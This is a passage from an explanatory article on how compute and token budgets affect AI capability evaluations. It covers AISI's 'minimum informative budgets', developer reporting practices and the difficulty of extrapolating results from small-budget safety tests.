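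Becker argues that benchmark designers often set small budgets because they can't afford larger ones. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, each task would take hundreds of dollars' worth of a person's time, while agents spend a few dollars at most. Becker would let agents work until their scores level off or, where cost matters, until they have cost more than a human would. The second rule lets an evaluator stop even if the score is still rising. It is much better suited to an employer deciding whether to use agents than to a test of what a hostile state could do.

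Evaluators can save money by reserving the largest budgets for the hardest tasks, as AISI now does. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which a model has stopped solving new tasks.

Developers have also started to change their reporting. AISI writes that leading providers are adopting better practices, and METR points to an OpenAI curve showing how the chance of solving a famous geometry problem varied with test-time compute. But developers still commonly compare models with a single human threshold. For some research tasks, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5 compares the model's score with the score a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. Better reporting also won't help if the tasks are too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the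 abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Forecasting scores from small-budget runs would avoid much of the expense of large ones, but AISI still lists this as an open problem. The EdgeBench curves showed that average scores are often predictable one doubling ahead, but a safety test may depend on whether a model can complete one particular attack. If the model fails all ten attempts at a small budget, its true success rate at that budget could still be as high as 26%, and the failures show no trend to extrapolate to a larger budget. According to Brown's slides, the only way to know for sure how a model will do on month-long work is to run it for a month.

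Runs with few tokens can help an evaluator choose a sensible minimum budget for longer tasks. If a model solves one-hour hacking tasks with 2 million tokens, AISI's relation between human time and tokens suggests that it would need 16 to 40 million for a 20-hour task. That range includes the minimum of 30 million that models needed on The Last Ones. The estimate doesn't predict whether a model will succeed with 40 million tokens, but it shows that a failure with 10 million is weak evidence of safety.
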